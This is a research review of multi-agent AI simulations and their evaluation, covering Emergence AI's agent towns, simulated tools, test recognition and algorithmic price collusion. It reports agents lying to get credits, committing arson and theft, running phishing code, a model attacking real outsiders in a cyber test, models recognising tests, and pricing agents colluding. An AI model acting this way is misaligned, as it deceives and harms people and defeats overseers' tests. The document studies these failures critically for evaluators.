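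The mixed town's figures are harder to reconcile, because the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 violations instead of 352. The two counts may follow different rules or come from different runs. The paper also reports 28 arsons by one Gemini agent, Flora, in a table but 56 in a narrative account. These discrepancies don't affect the broad contrast between the towns, but they make small differences hard to trust.

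The breakdown by model shows how well a uniform town would have predicted the mixed one:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The Claude result attracted the most attention. The company's summary suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, writes that Claude agents "began engaging in theft, coercion, and other misconduct". The paper records three such acts, all by Kade, one of the two Claude agents. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. The other Claude agent committed no violations.

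Kade committed no such acts in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. At the mixed town's rate of three in 4,122 actions, it would have had about a 26 per cent chance of committing none. That figure is probably too low, because it treats the three acts as independent when they belong to one quarrel. The mixed town showed that Kade could retaliate when provoked, which the all-Claude town couldn't reveal because nobody there burned anything down. The difference between the towns is weak evidence that Kade's norms had changed.

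Grok's tenfold drop is a larger reversal. At the rate seen in the all-Grok town, the three Grok agents in the mixed town would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10. Akkil and colleagues think that the better-behaved majority restrained them. But the all-Grok town was full of retaliation from its first hours, so some of the drop may have come from having fewer agents who would retaliate. Suppose each Grok agent responds to an attack with another attack 90 per cent of the time, and other agents never do. In an all-Grok town, a first attack leads to ten attacks on average, including itself. In the mixed town, only two of a Grok agent's nine possible targets are also Grok agents, so its first attack on a random target leads to about three. In this example, violence falls by 70 per cent without any agent becoming less likely to retaliate when attacked.

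The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the job. The three Grok agents in the mixed town held only three of the ten jobs, while the all-Grok average covers all ten. Akkil and colleagues respond that Kade, the town's risk researcher, had a violation rate of 3.6 per cent when run by Grok in the all-Grok town and 0.07 per cent when run by Claude in the mixed one. That comparison keeps the job the same but changes both the model and the neighbours. Rotating the models through the jobs over repeated mixed runs would separate these effects.

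The jobs and rules also encouraged conflict. The instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", while adding that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist was told to take what it could. A purchasing agent would not need such instructions, so the crime rates are weak evidence of how often it would break its own rules. The finding that a model's behaviour depends on its neighbours is more likely to carry over, although the size of the effect may not.

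Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration several times and the qualitative outcomes were consistent, but they report only one representative run for each. Readers therefore can't compare differences between towns with differences between runs of the same town. The researchers reject causal claims about the models and any ranking of them. They also used each company's cheaper models rather than its flagships.

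### Longer runs

A short test would have missed some of these outcomes. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules, but they didn't do what they needed to survive, and all ten died within a week. An evaluator who measured only crime on the first day would have ranked them alongside Claude.

Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns had clearly diverged within the first week, so early monitoring might predict the eventual outcome. Early monitoring works for predicting the broad contrast in violence, but less well for predicting the total number of flags. Extending the daily average from the first seven days gives about 310 flags for the mixed town and 605 for the Gemini town, while the final figures were 600 and 1,018. In the mixed town, 162 flags came on the eleventh day alone.

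A one-week test would have found neither crime nor deception in the Claude agents' town. The classifier flagged nothing there for nine days, then 29 actions between the tenth day and the end. Checks against the credit records confirmed that 18 of these were lies, typically an agent claiming to have no credits left and asking the others for gifts. The other 11 came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because an agent that told the same lie to five others was flagged five times. With so few episodes, the delay could be chance.

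A plateau in recorded crime can also mislead. Crime in the mixed town eventually stopped rising, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect internal restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven agents, most of the town's inhabitants, had died, and the company's summary links the plateau to these deaths. An evaluator who saw only the crime total might wrongly think the town had become safer.

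Emergence AI's second experiment, which began in June 2026, introduced deliberate attacks after the agents had lived together for a few days. Seven simulated towns used a single model each and an eighth used a mixture, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). The single-model towns ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each town again had ten agents. The mixed town explains why Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, counts eight simulations, while Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven.

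The trial lasted 16 days, but the Grok town again ended on the fourth day. According to a Bulgarian report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* (2026), its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. An early collapse with a newer Grok model makes the first seem less likely to be chance, although the two experiments share many rules.

On the fourth day, the researchers sent phishing messages that promised free credits and supplied code for the agents to run. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes and others received warnings. Another agent still used the code to increase its balance, and burned down the bank three days later. The agent that had identified the attack later copied the attacker's style to trick its neighbours. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. Forty-six hours after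 the campaign ended, a Gemini agent found the attacker's link in an old message and tried to open it.

An evaluator who checked only whether an agent recognised the phishing message would have recorded a success in the Gemini town. One who stopped an hour after that, or cleared the notes, would have missed the later attempt to open the link. None of the towns the researchers examined removed the traces of the attack, so the danger remained after the messages stopped.

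False beliefs also persisted after agents had corrected them. On the tenth day, a forged notice claimed that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down the towns. The DeepSeek agents took 2 hours and 45 minutes to establish that no such law existed. Over the next five days, they still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 by the agent that had published the correction. This resembles the AI Village's long search for a non-existent list, except that these agents had found the right answer, and even the one that published it didn't use it consistently.

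Each town also developed its own jargon, with one agent introducing an expression and the others adopting it within days. GPT-5.5 agents used "clean null" to mean that they had checked something and found nothing. They also dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while the Gemini agents' messages became longer. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, sees clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent. Jargon does make monitoring harder, but people who work together also develop shorthand without meaning to hide anything. The researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether the language becomes more obscure when agents believe that humans are watching.

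Emergence AI sells agent systems to businesses, and Nitta argues that these systems need formal verification, a mathematical proof that software can't break specified rules. The phishing results suggest that an agent's judgement is a poor last defence, and a system that blocks unknown code would have stopped some of the harm. But both experiments compared different language models under the same rules. Neither compared otherwise identical towns with and without a formally verified safeguard, so the case for formal verification rests more on argument than on the experiments.

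### What an evaluator could extrapolate

Evidence that a failure is possible generalises best to other deployments. If agents save malicious code in their notes during a two-week test, a longer deployment with the same model, notes and tools can fail in the same way. Some differences between models also held when the mix of agents changed. Gemini agents broke the rules far more often than Claude agents in both the uniform towns and the mixed one, so an evaluator choosing between those two models would have made the same choice using either result. Gemini and Grok would have looked much more alike in the uniform towns than in the mixed one.

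Estimates of how often something happens are much less reliable, and so are claims that it won't happen. Agreement among Llama 3 70B agents could disappear above about 50 agents, and the effect of AI agents on human consensus could reverse as their share increased. The deception in the Claude town appeared only after nine uneventful days. In each case, someone who saw only the results on one side of the change could not have predicted those on the other. Rewording a prompt might also move any of these thresholds.

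An evaluator who can run only a few full-sized simulations could learn more by spreading runs across a range of group sizes than by repeating the smallest test. For the purchasing firm, 80 runs with five agents take 400 agent decisions per step. The same 400 would cover 16 runs with five agents, four with 20, two with 50 and one with 100, with 40 left over. The single run with 100 agents can't give a useful failure rate, but if it ends in a state that none of the smaller groups reached, the firm knows that it can't simply scale up the smaller groups' results.

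## Experiments on simulated tools, surroundings and test recognition

Even a test with all 100 purchasing agents has to imitate the supplier websites, the order database and the people who answer the agents' messages, because the firm can't let an unproven system place real orders. A poor imitation can change what the agents do and can reveal that they are in a test.

### When a language model plays the software

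The quickest way to imitate many tools is to have a language model simulate them. When an agent orders 40 boxes of paper, a second model reads the command and writes the reply that a database would give. Real software also stores the order, and its later replies depend on what it stored. A language model has to work out what the order changed and keep its later replies consistent with that. If it fails to deduct the price of the paper from the budget, the simulated state no longer matches what real software would have stored.

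In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make such mistakes. They define fidelity as predicting both the reply to a command and the stored data afterwards. They collected 400 commands from 167 small software environments and gave each model the full data as it stood before the command, along with the code that carries the command out. They ran that code to get the right answer. A predicted reply counted as correct only if its text matched exactly, and predicted data only if every stored value matched.

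All seven models they tested got the state right at least 99 per cent of the time when a command changed nothing. When it changed something, they were right in only 10 to 23 per cent of cases. Here is how the results depended on the number of changes, with GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as an example:

| Changes to the stored data | GLM-5, correct reply | GLM-5, correct state | Correct state, range across seven models |
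|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% | 36–72% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% | 8–28% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% | 24–36% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% | 6–30% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% | 0–4% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 70% | 28% | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Models did worst when one command had several different effects. They often left out side effects, such as the log entry that the software creates when someone returns equipment. They also couldn't predict values that depend on the clock. They sometimes invented rules. Given three valid wildlife sightings to record, one model rejected them as duplicates within a minute of one another, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes.

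Exact matching is a strict standard, since a timestamp that is off by 34 seconds would rarely affect a safety test. But only about a quarter of the failures on states with three or more changes involved such a value. Even if we counted all of GPT-5.4's failures of this kind as correct, it would have got at most 42 per cent of these states right.

An evaluator may miss these errors because the reply often looks correct. For four of the seven models, at least half of the wrong states with three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. In the purchasing firm, an order might reduce the budget, reserve stock, set a delivery date, notify a manager and add a line to the audit log. If the imitation database confirms the order but doesn't reduce the budget, the next agent will overspend, and the evaluator may blame the agents. The error can also reach all 100 agents at once, as the false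 price in the shared file did.

These figures probably understate the problem for a long simulation. Liu and colleagues supplied the correct data before every command, so an error in one prediction couldn't affect the next. They also supplied the code, but an evaluator who has the code can usually run it instead of simulating it. A language model is most useful where the code is unavailable, as with a supplier's website, and its accuracy there needs separate checking. A small model trained for the task got 45.3 per cent of all states right, compared with 42.3 per cent for the best of the seven, but only 2 per cent when a command made five changes.

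### What a controlled environment leaves out

One of the main attractions of a simulated environment is that it keeps good records of every change. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 1,072 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated tools while another model, playing the user, pressures it. In one scenario, an agent handles building permits, and a summary lists a building as having passed every inspection although the source records show that the fire inspection is still pending. The user mentions a deadline and asks the agent not to reopen the matter. In the recorded run, the agent checked the records, ignored the contradiction and moved the permit to final closeout.

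The evaluator controls which records conflict, what the agent can see, which tools it has and which actions count as unsafe. The system logs every tool call and change of state, so the evaluator can tell whether the agent never checked the records or checked and ignored them. The main judge labelled 47.1 per cent of episodes unsafe across 12 agents. An instruction that stressed the limits of the agent's authority lowered this rate for most models, though it helped less when the danger came from misleading information.

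Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their environments can't fully reproduce ambiguity, unreliable tools, or the tension between finishing a task and staying safe. Unreliable tools may matter a good deal, because Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. An agent that stays within its limits while every tool works may look for a way around them when the approval system is down.

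The study also risks shared blind spots because GPT-5.4 expanded the scenarios, built the tools, played the user and served as the main judge. Three other models mostly agreed with its verdicts, which suggests the labels are fairly stable but doesn't show that the scenarios resemble a real office. The main experiment limited each episode to four turns and tested one agent at a time.

### A simulated shop and a real one

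Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has helped to run the same kind of business in simulation and in the real world. Its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a formula determines how much customers buy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one run, the agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

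Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month with help from Andon Labs. The agent lost money. As in the simulation, it sometimes treated invented details as real. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and once claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer.

Other failures depended on real customers. Employees persuaded the agent over chat to give them discounts and free goods, and after one employee asked for a tungsten cube, the agent stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. *Vending-Bench* couldn't have shown these failures, because its simulated customers couldn't haggle or make odd requests. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the models and goods also differed. Each business also had only one agent in charge. Still, the comparison gives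 the purchasing firm good reason to simulate suppliers who bargain, flatter and change their minds.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Missing customers and invented data can also make a simulation look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each type of traditional test, but mistook 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Many tests were recognisable from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the mistakes were understandable because the users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

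In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models on 746 conversations and agent runs. They measured how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Within each closed-source family, the newest model scored highest.

The researchers also found that which model produced the real conversations accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like they seemed, and that ignoring this could change the ranking of the models. More importantly, both studies asked the models directly, and a purchasing agent that could identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted while placing orders.

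Evaluators often look for unprompted recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. This can miss a lot, since a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models on questions designed to measure honesty. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, yet a simple classifier could partly separate tests from ordinary conversations using the model's internal activity. The strength of this internal signal on a given question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The classifier may respond partly to the style of the questions, so its results don't prove that the models believed they were in a test.

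### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers can check whether recognition matters by varying what a model is told about being tested while keeping the task the same. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The bias shrank in almost all models. It nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

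This shows that the models can act on the information, but telling a model about a test is different from letting it suspect one. The added sentence may also work as a warning to be careful, like the reminder about authority in the permit office. Evidence on what models do with their own suspicions is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), stated awareness of a test stayed below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models and didn't explain the main result.

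After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real outsiders during one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated cyber challenges to see how often models would do something similar (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). The paper separates two beliefs that could distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because nobody would get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. But a model may hold back and look safer than it is if it thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

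In experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 per cent of runs, but stated in 89 per cent that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60 per cent of runs and rarely raised the possibility of an alignment test. Anthropic's later models attempted attacks far less often (0.3 per cent of runs for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5), but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

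A model calling its target simulated is not enough reason to dismiss an attack. In another experiment, the researchers had Mythos 5 resume its original task from a summary of its earlier work, which they edited to include evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 such edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Because evidence that the target was real didn't stop the attacks, believing it was simulated probably wasn't their main cause. However, this experiment also took place in a simulation, so some doubt remains.

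All these studies tested single agents, and test recognition could matter more in a group. Suppose each purchasing agent has a 2 per cent chance per run of deciding that it is in a test and writing this in the shared file. If the chances are independent, at least one of five agents will do so in about 10 per cent of runs, and at least one of 100 in about 87 per cent. Evaluation awareness could then be more likely to undermine a full-sized test than a small one. I don't know of an experiment that has measured this.

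### Making tests more realistic

Simulations can avoid the usual signs of a test by reusing real situations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Rates of test recognition in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the method also predicted the frequency to within a factor of about two to five.

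The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so improving the environment would have helped these predictions more than improving the conversations.

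Tools are harder to reproduce, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. The OpenAI team had a language model imitate the tools in internal coding sessions, then asked a second model to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first, the second model mistook simulated runs for real ones only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

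A simulation can look realistic enough to fool a judge and still be incorrect. *EnvSimBench* shows that a simulator can give a good reply while its stored data is wrong. The OpenAI simulator reduces this risk by running some commands in a real copy of the code, which may matter more for safety than the wording of its replies.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two further techniques. In the first, the simulator drafts several possible actions, prompts a copy of the tested model for ways to make them more realistic, and picks the best. The second places the tested model inside software that resembles a real coding tool. Using both made tests harder to distinguish from real use than using either alone. The first technique can remove only the signs of a test that the copy detects and reports.

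Simulations should keep some of the clues that make an agent suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion that comes from the task from suspicion that comes from the environment. If a supplier's strange quotation makes a purchasing agent suspect a test, it would probably do so in the deployment too, so the test still represents the deployment fairly. If the agent becomes suspicious because the supplier's prices haven't changed for a month, the test has a flaw that the deployment won't have. The institute's researchers could separate the two kinds of suspicion by running real tasks from their own staff through the test software.

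### When more realism makes a test worse

The most realistic test would use the real websites, but Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to forecast. For the purchasing firm, that could mean binding orders, leaked prices or a supplier who stops answering.

Live systems also make it harder to work out why something happened. Suppose the firm adds an approval rule and false prices become rarer. The rule may have worked, or a supplier may have fixed its website. In a simulation, the firm can replay the same day with and without the rule.

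Samples of realistic traffic may also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. To study it, the evaluator has to create unusual conditions, which makes the test less representative and may make it easier for the model to recognise as a test.

Jia and colleagues propose adding realism in stages: first uncertainty and tool failures in the simulator, then test versions of real applications, and finally limited real work in which humans approve consequential actions. The purchasing firm could begin by running its own ordering software on a copy of its database and recording real outages at its suppliers' websites. It could then replay an outage just after one agent saves a false price, and rerun the same day without the outage to see whether the false price still spreads.

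## Pricing algorithms in simulations and in real markets

Researchers can rarely compare a multi-agent simulation with a real market that uses similar programs, but pricing is a partial exception. In 2020 a very simple simulation raised the concern that pricing programs might learn to collude without anyone telling them to. The same year, economists published evidence from German petrol stations that had probably started using pricing software.

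### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers. Each seller's product costs 1 to make, and customers buy less of it when its price rises or the rival's price falls. If each seller maximized its own profit in a single period, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. The sellers choose from 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

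Each seller is a program that uses Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. It starts out knowing nothing about its customers or its rival. It keeps a table that gives a value to each price it could charge, depending on what both sellers charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible new ones, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

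new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next period)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one result can move an entry. The discount factor δ, 0.95, sets how much the next period counts relative to this one. If an entry is 5, the seller earns 0.3 and the best value available next period is 6, the entry rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15.

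The programs also have to experiment to find out what other prices earn. At first they choose at random, and then they increasingly pick the price with the highest value. After 100,000 periods they still choose at random 67 per cent of the time, and after a million about 2 per cent of the time.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

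A gain of zero means full competition and a gain of 100 per cent means perfect collusion. The gain averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might just have learned badly. Economists usually say sellers are colluding only if they keep prices high by rewarding cooperation and punishing anyone who undercuts. To look for punishment, the team forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by dropping to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and more than 95 per cent of these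 cuts were unprofitable.

Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and in the simulation they earned little more than the competitive profit. That is good evidence that the high prices depended on the sellers' responses to each other. Calvano and colleagues also changed other features of the market:

| Version of the simulation | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
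| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are three-quarters lower | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

The fall with three and four sellers reflects two effects. Collusion is harder in a larger group, but each program's table also grows, to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of experimentation stays the same. With more experimentation, the gain for three sellers rose to about 75 per cent. The team tested each change to the market separately, so the results don't show what happens when four unequal sellers face unstable demand.

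### Whether the sellers really colluded

Training took 850,000 periods on average at typical settings. In their critique *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate that with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to its total discounted earnings. A factor of 0.95 is far too low for a shop that changes its prices daily, but the objection also holds at a more realistic 0.9999, which corresponds to annual interest of 3.7 per cent with daily price changes. The cutoff is then 84,516 periods, or about 231 years, which is still only about a tenth of the training time.

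Ending the experimentation sooner doesn't help much. The critics studied a version with only two prices, competitive and monopoly, which let them list every possible strategy. With their standard settings, 46 per cent of runs ended in strategies that reward and punish. When experimentation faded ten times as fast, the share fell to 16 per cent, and when it faded a hundred times as fast, the share fell to 1 per cent.

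Calvano and colleagues anticipated some of this, noting that prices start to rise well before training ends and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. To test how much of that training would carry over, they gave each trained seller a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. But both partners had trained in the same simulated market. As den Boer and colleagues point out, a firm doesn't know its real customers' demand, and it can't learn this from a simulation. They also cite Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, who found that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market.

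The critics also doubt that the response to a price cut proves collusion. They construct two strategies that produce the same pattern by accident. Under these strategies, when seller A cuts its price, seller B cuts too, both then return to the high price, and A is worse off. But A never responds when B cuts. B could undercut A forever and earn about 9 per cent more per period, so B hasn't found its best strategy and the arrangement isn't stable.

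Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would expose that case. More importantly, Calvano and colleagues had checked whether each seller's final strategy was the best reply to the other's. Both sellers' strategies passed this test in about half of the runs, and the profit gain in those runs still averaged 85 per cent. A seller charging well above the competitive price can always gain immediately by cutting it. If keeping the price high is still its best strategy, the later consequences of a cut must outweigh that gain. For those runs, the best-reply test is therefore better evidence of collusion than the pattern of prices.

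In the two-price version, by contrast, both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, although only about 43 per cent of the runs shown in detail ended in collusive strategies. Some of the high prices must therefore have had another cause. The critics don't claim that the same proportions hold with 15 prices, and they would have little basis for doing so. Their version simplifies a model that was already simplified, and Klein found in a related simulation, in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, that the programs settled into collusion when few prices were available but increasingly produced cycles of high prices when there were more.

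The range of available prices also raises the sellers' profits early in training. Since most of the 15 prices lie above the competitive price, two sellers that choose at random score about 50 per cent on the profit measure. If the range were centred on the competitive price, random sellers would earn over a fifth less than competitive ones. This undermines claims about profits during training, but it doesn't explain the final prices, because the sellers without memory chose from the same range and ended up close to the competitive profit.

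Another group of critics, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, changed how the programs learn. In *Learning to Charge More* (2025), programs that learn only from the price they charged can keep prices near the monopoly level, while those that also work out what other prices would have earned set competitive prices. In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), attributed the disagreement to how the programs explore, and argued that programs that experiment at random learn genuine collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the same team accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, and examined how the rate and type of exploration separate these cases from genuine collusion. These replies defend the mechanism reasonably well, but extensive random experimentation is also why training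 takes so long.

The remaining assumption is that the sellers are identical, with both programs using the same method and settings and starting at the same moment. Den Boer and colleagues set a Q-learning seller against one using Exp3, a well-known alternative, with a discount factor of 0.9999. The Exp3 seller did better than a second Q-learner would have, and the Q-learner's score, which counts profits during training, fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The version of *Artificial Collusion* that *Management Science* published in June 2026 suggests that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their programs so closely.

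### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public list shows which stations adopted it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from detailed price records. They looked for dates when a station's behaviour changed abruptly on several markers of algorithmic pricing. For example, a station might suddenly go from changing its price four times a day to twelve. Most of the abrupt changes came around the time the software spread, which makes the inference more believable.

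Comparing adopters with other stations could still be misleading. An owner who expects a nearby rival to close might buy the software and raise prices for the same reason. The team therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. Headquarters' decision affects whether a station gets the software, but is less likely to be a response to that station's local conditions.

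Adopting a pricing algorithm raised margins (price minus cost) only at fuel stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, the 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reports that margins did not change when one station adopted an algorithm and rose 28 per cent when both did. A rise of that size would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents.

These contrasts are more informative than the average. If the software simply predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have profited from it too. The effect appeared only when both stations adopted the software, which also suggests that it comes from how the two programs' prices interact.

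The researchers saw prices but not code, so the study can't show what the programs were doing. Two Q-learners punishing each other would fit the data, but other explanations would also fit. Both stations might buy their software from one supplier, which coordinates them through it, a possibility two members of the team discuss (Clark and Ershov, 2023, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). Or both programs might follow a programmed rule to match any price cut immediately, so neither station would gain much by cutting.

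The programs might even be making a statistical mistake. If two stations raise their prices together, each loses few customers, because nowhere nearby is cheaper. A program that ignores the rival would underestimate how much its customers care about price, and raise its price again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing methods can produce high prices in this general way, without punishment or exact synchronisation between firms.

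Q-learning from scratch is among the least likely explanations. A station that changed its price ten times a day would need about 233 years to complete 850,000 periods, but the working paper appeared only three years after the software became widely available. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, finds little evidence that the method is widespread in commercial pricing. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) concludes more generally that researchers can't tell from existing field data which features of the algorithms or the markets raise prices.

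### Language models as pricing agents

An LLM agent can set a sensible price on its first day, so the objection about training time may not apply to it. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, examined whether such agents reach prices above the competitive level, whether they do so without instructions to collude, and what drives the behaviour. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports their finding that LLM agents do collude, possibly faster than programs that learn by trial and error, and that this holds across variations in the prompt. Prices can stay high across prompts even if the wording affects how high they go, so a firm would still have to test its own instructions.

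A similar result from a very different kind of agent strengthens the case that collusion is possible, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same. A Q-learner discovers punishment by trying thousands of price cuts. A language model was probably trained on text about price wars, and may avoid starting one without having experienced the consequences.

Real sellers are also unlikely to use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* lists differences in capability, algorithm, prompt, information and update frequency, and investigates which of them matter for collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tests mixtures of language models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used.

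In that market, modelling two different sellers as two average ones can give the wrong prediction. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and return to the competitive price for good if either undercuts. A seller gains by undercutting if its discount factor is below about 0.4. Two sellers with factors of 0.95 and 0.25 have an average of 0.6, so a model with two average sellers would predict stable collusion. In the mixed pair, the seller with a factor of 0.25 would undercut immediately.

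Differences between sellers' algorithms don't always lower prices. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment in which a more advanced learner exploited a Q-learner instead of colluding with it. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that prices can rise above the competitive level without any threats. For example, they end up near the monopoly level when one seller uses a method that does nearly as well as the best fixed price in hindsight and the other just maximises its own revenue. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test with two copies of one model shows the worst case.

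None of these experiments has a real-market counterpart like the petrol-station study. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that firms began using LLMs for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to be available.

### Which claims survived

The claim that pricing algorithms can reach high prices without communicating has held up best. Q-learners, language models and simpler pricing methods have all done so in simulations. Whether a firm would choose such a program is a separate question, and the critics' results against Exp3 give it some reason not to.

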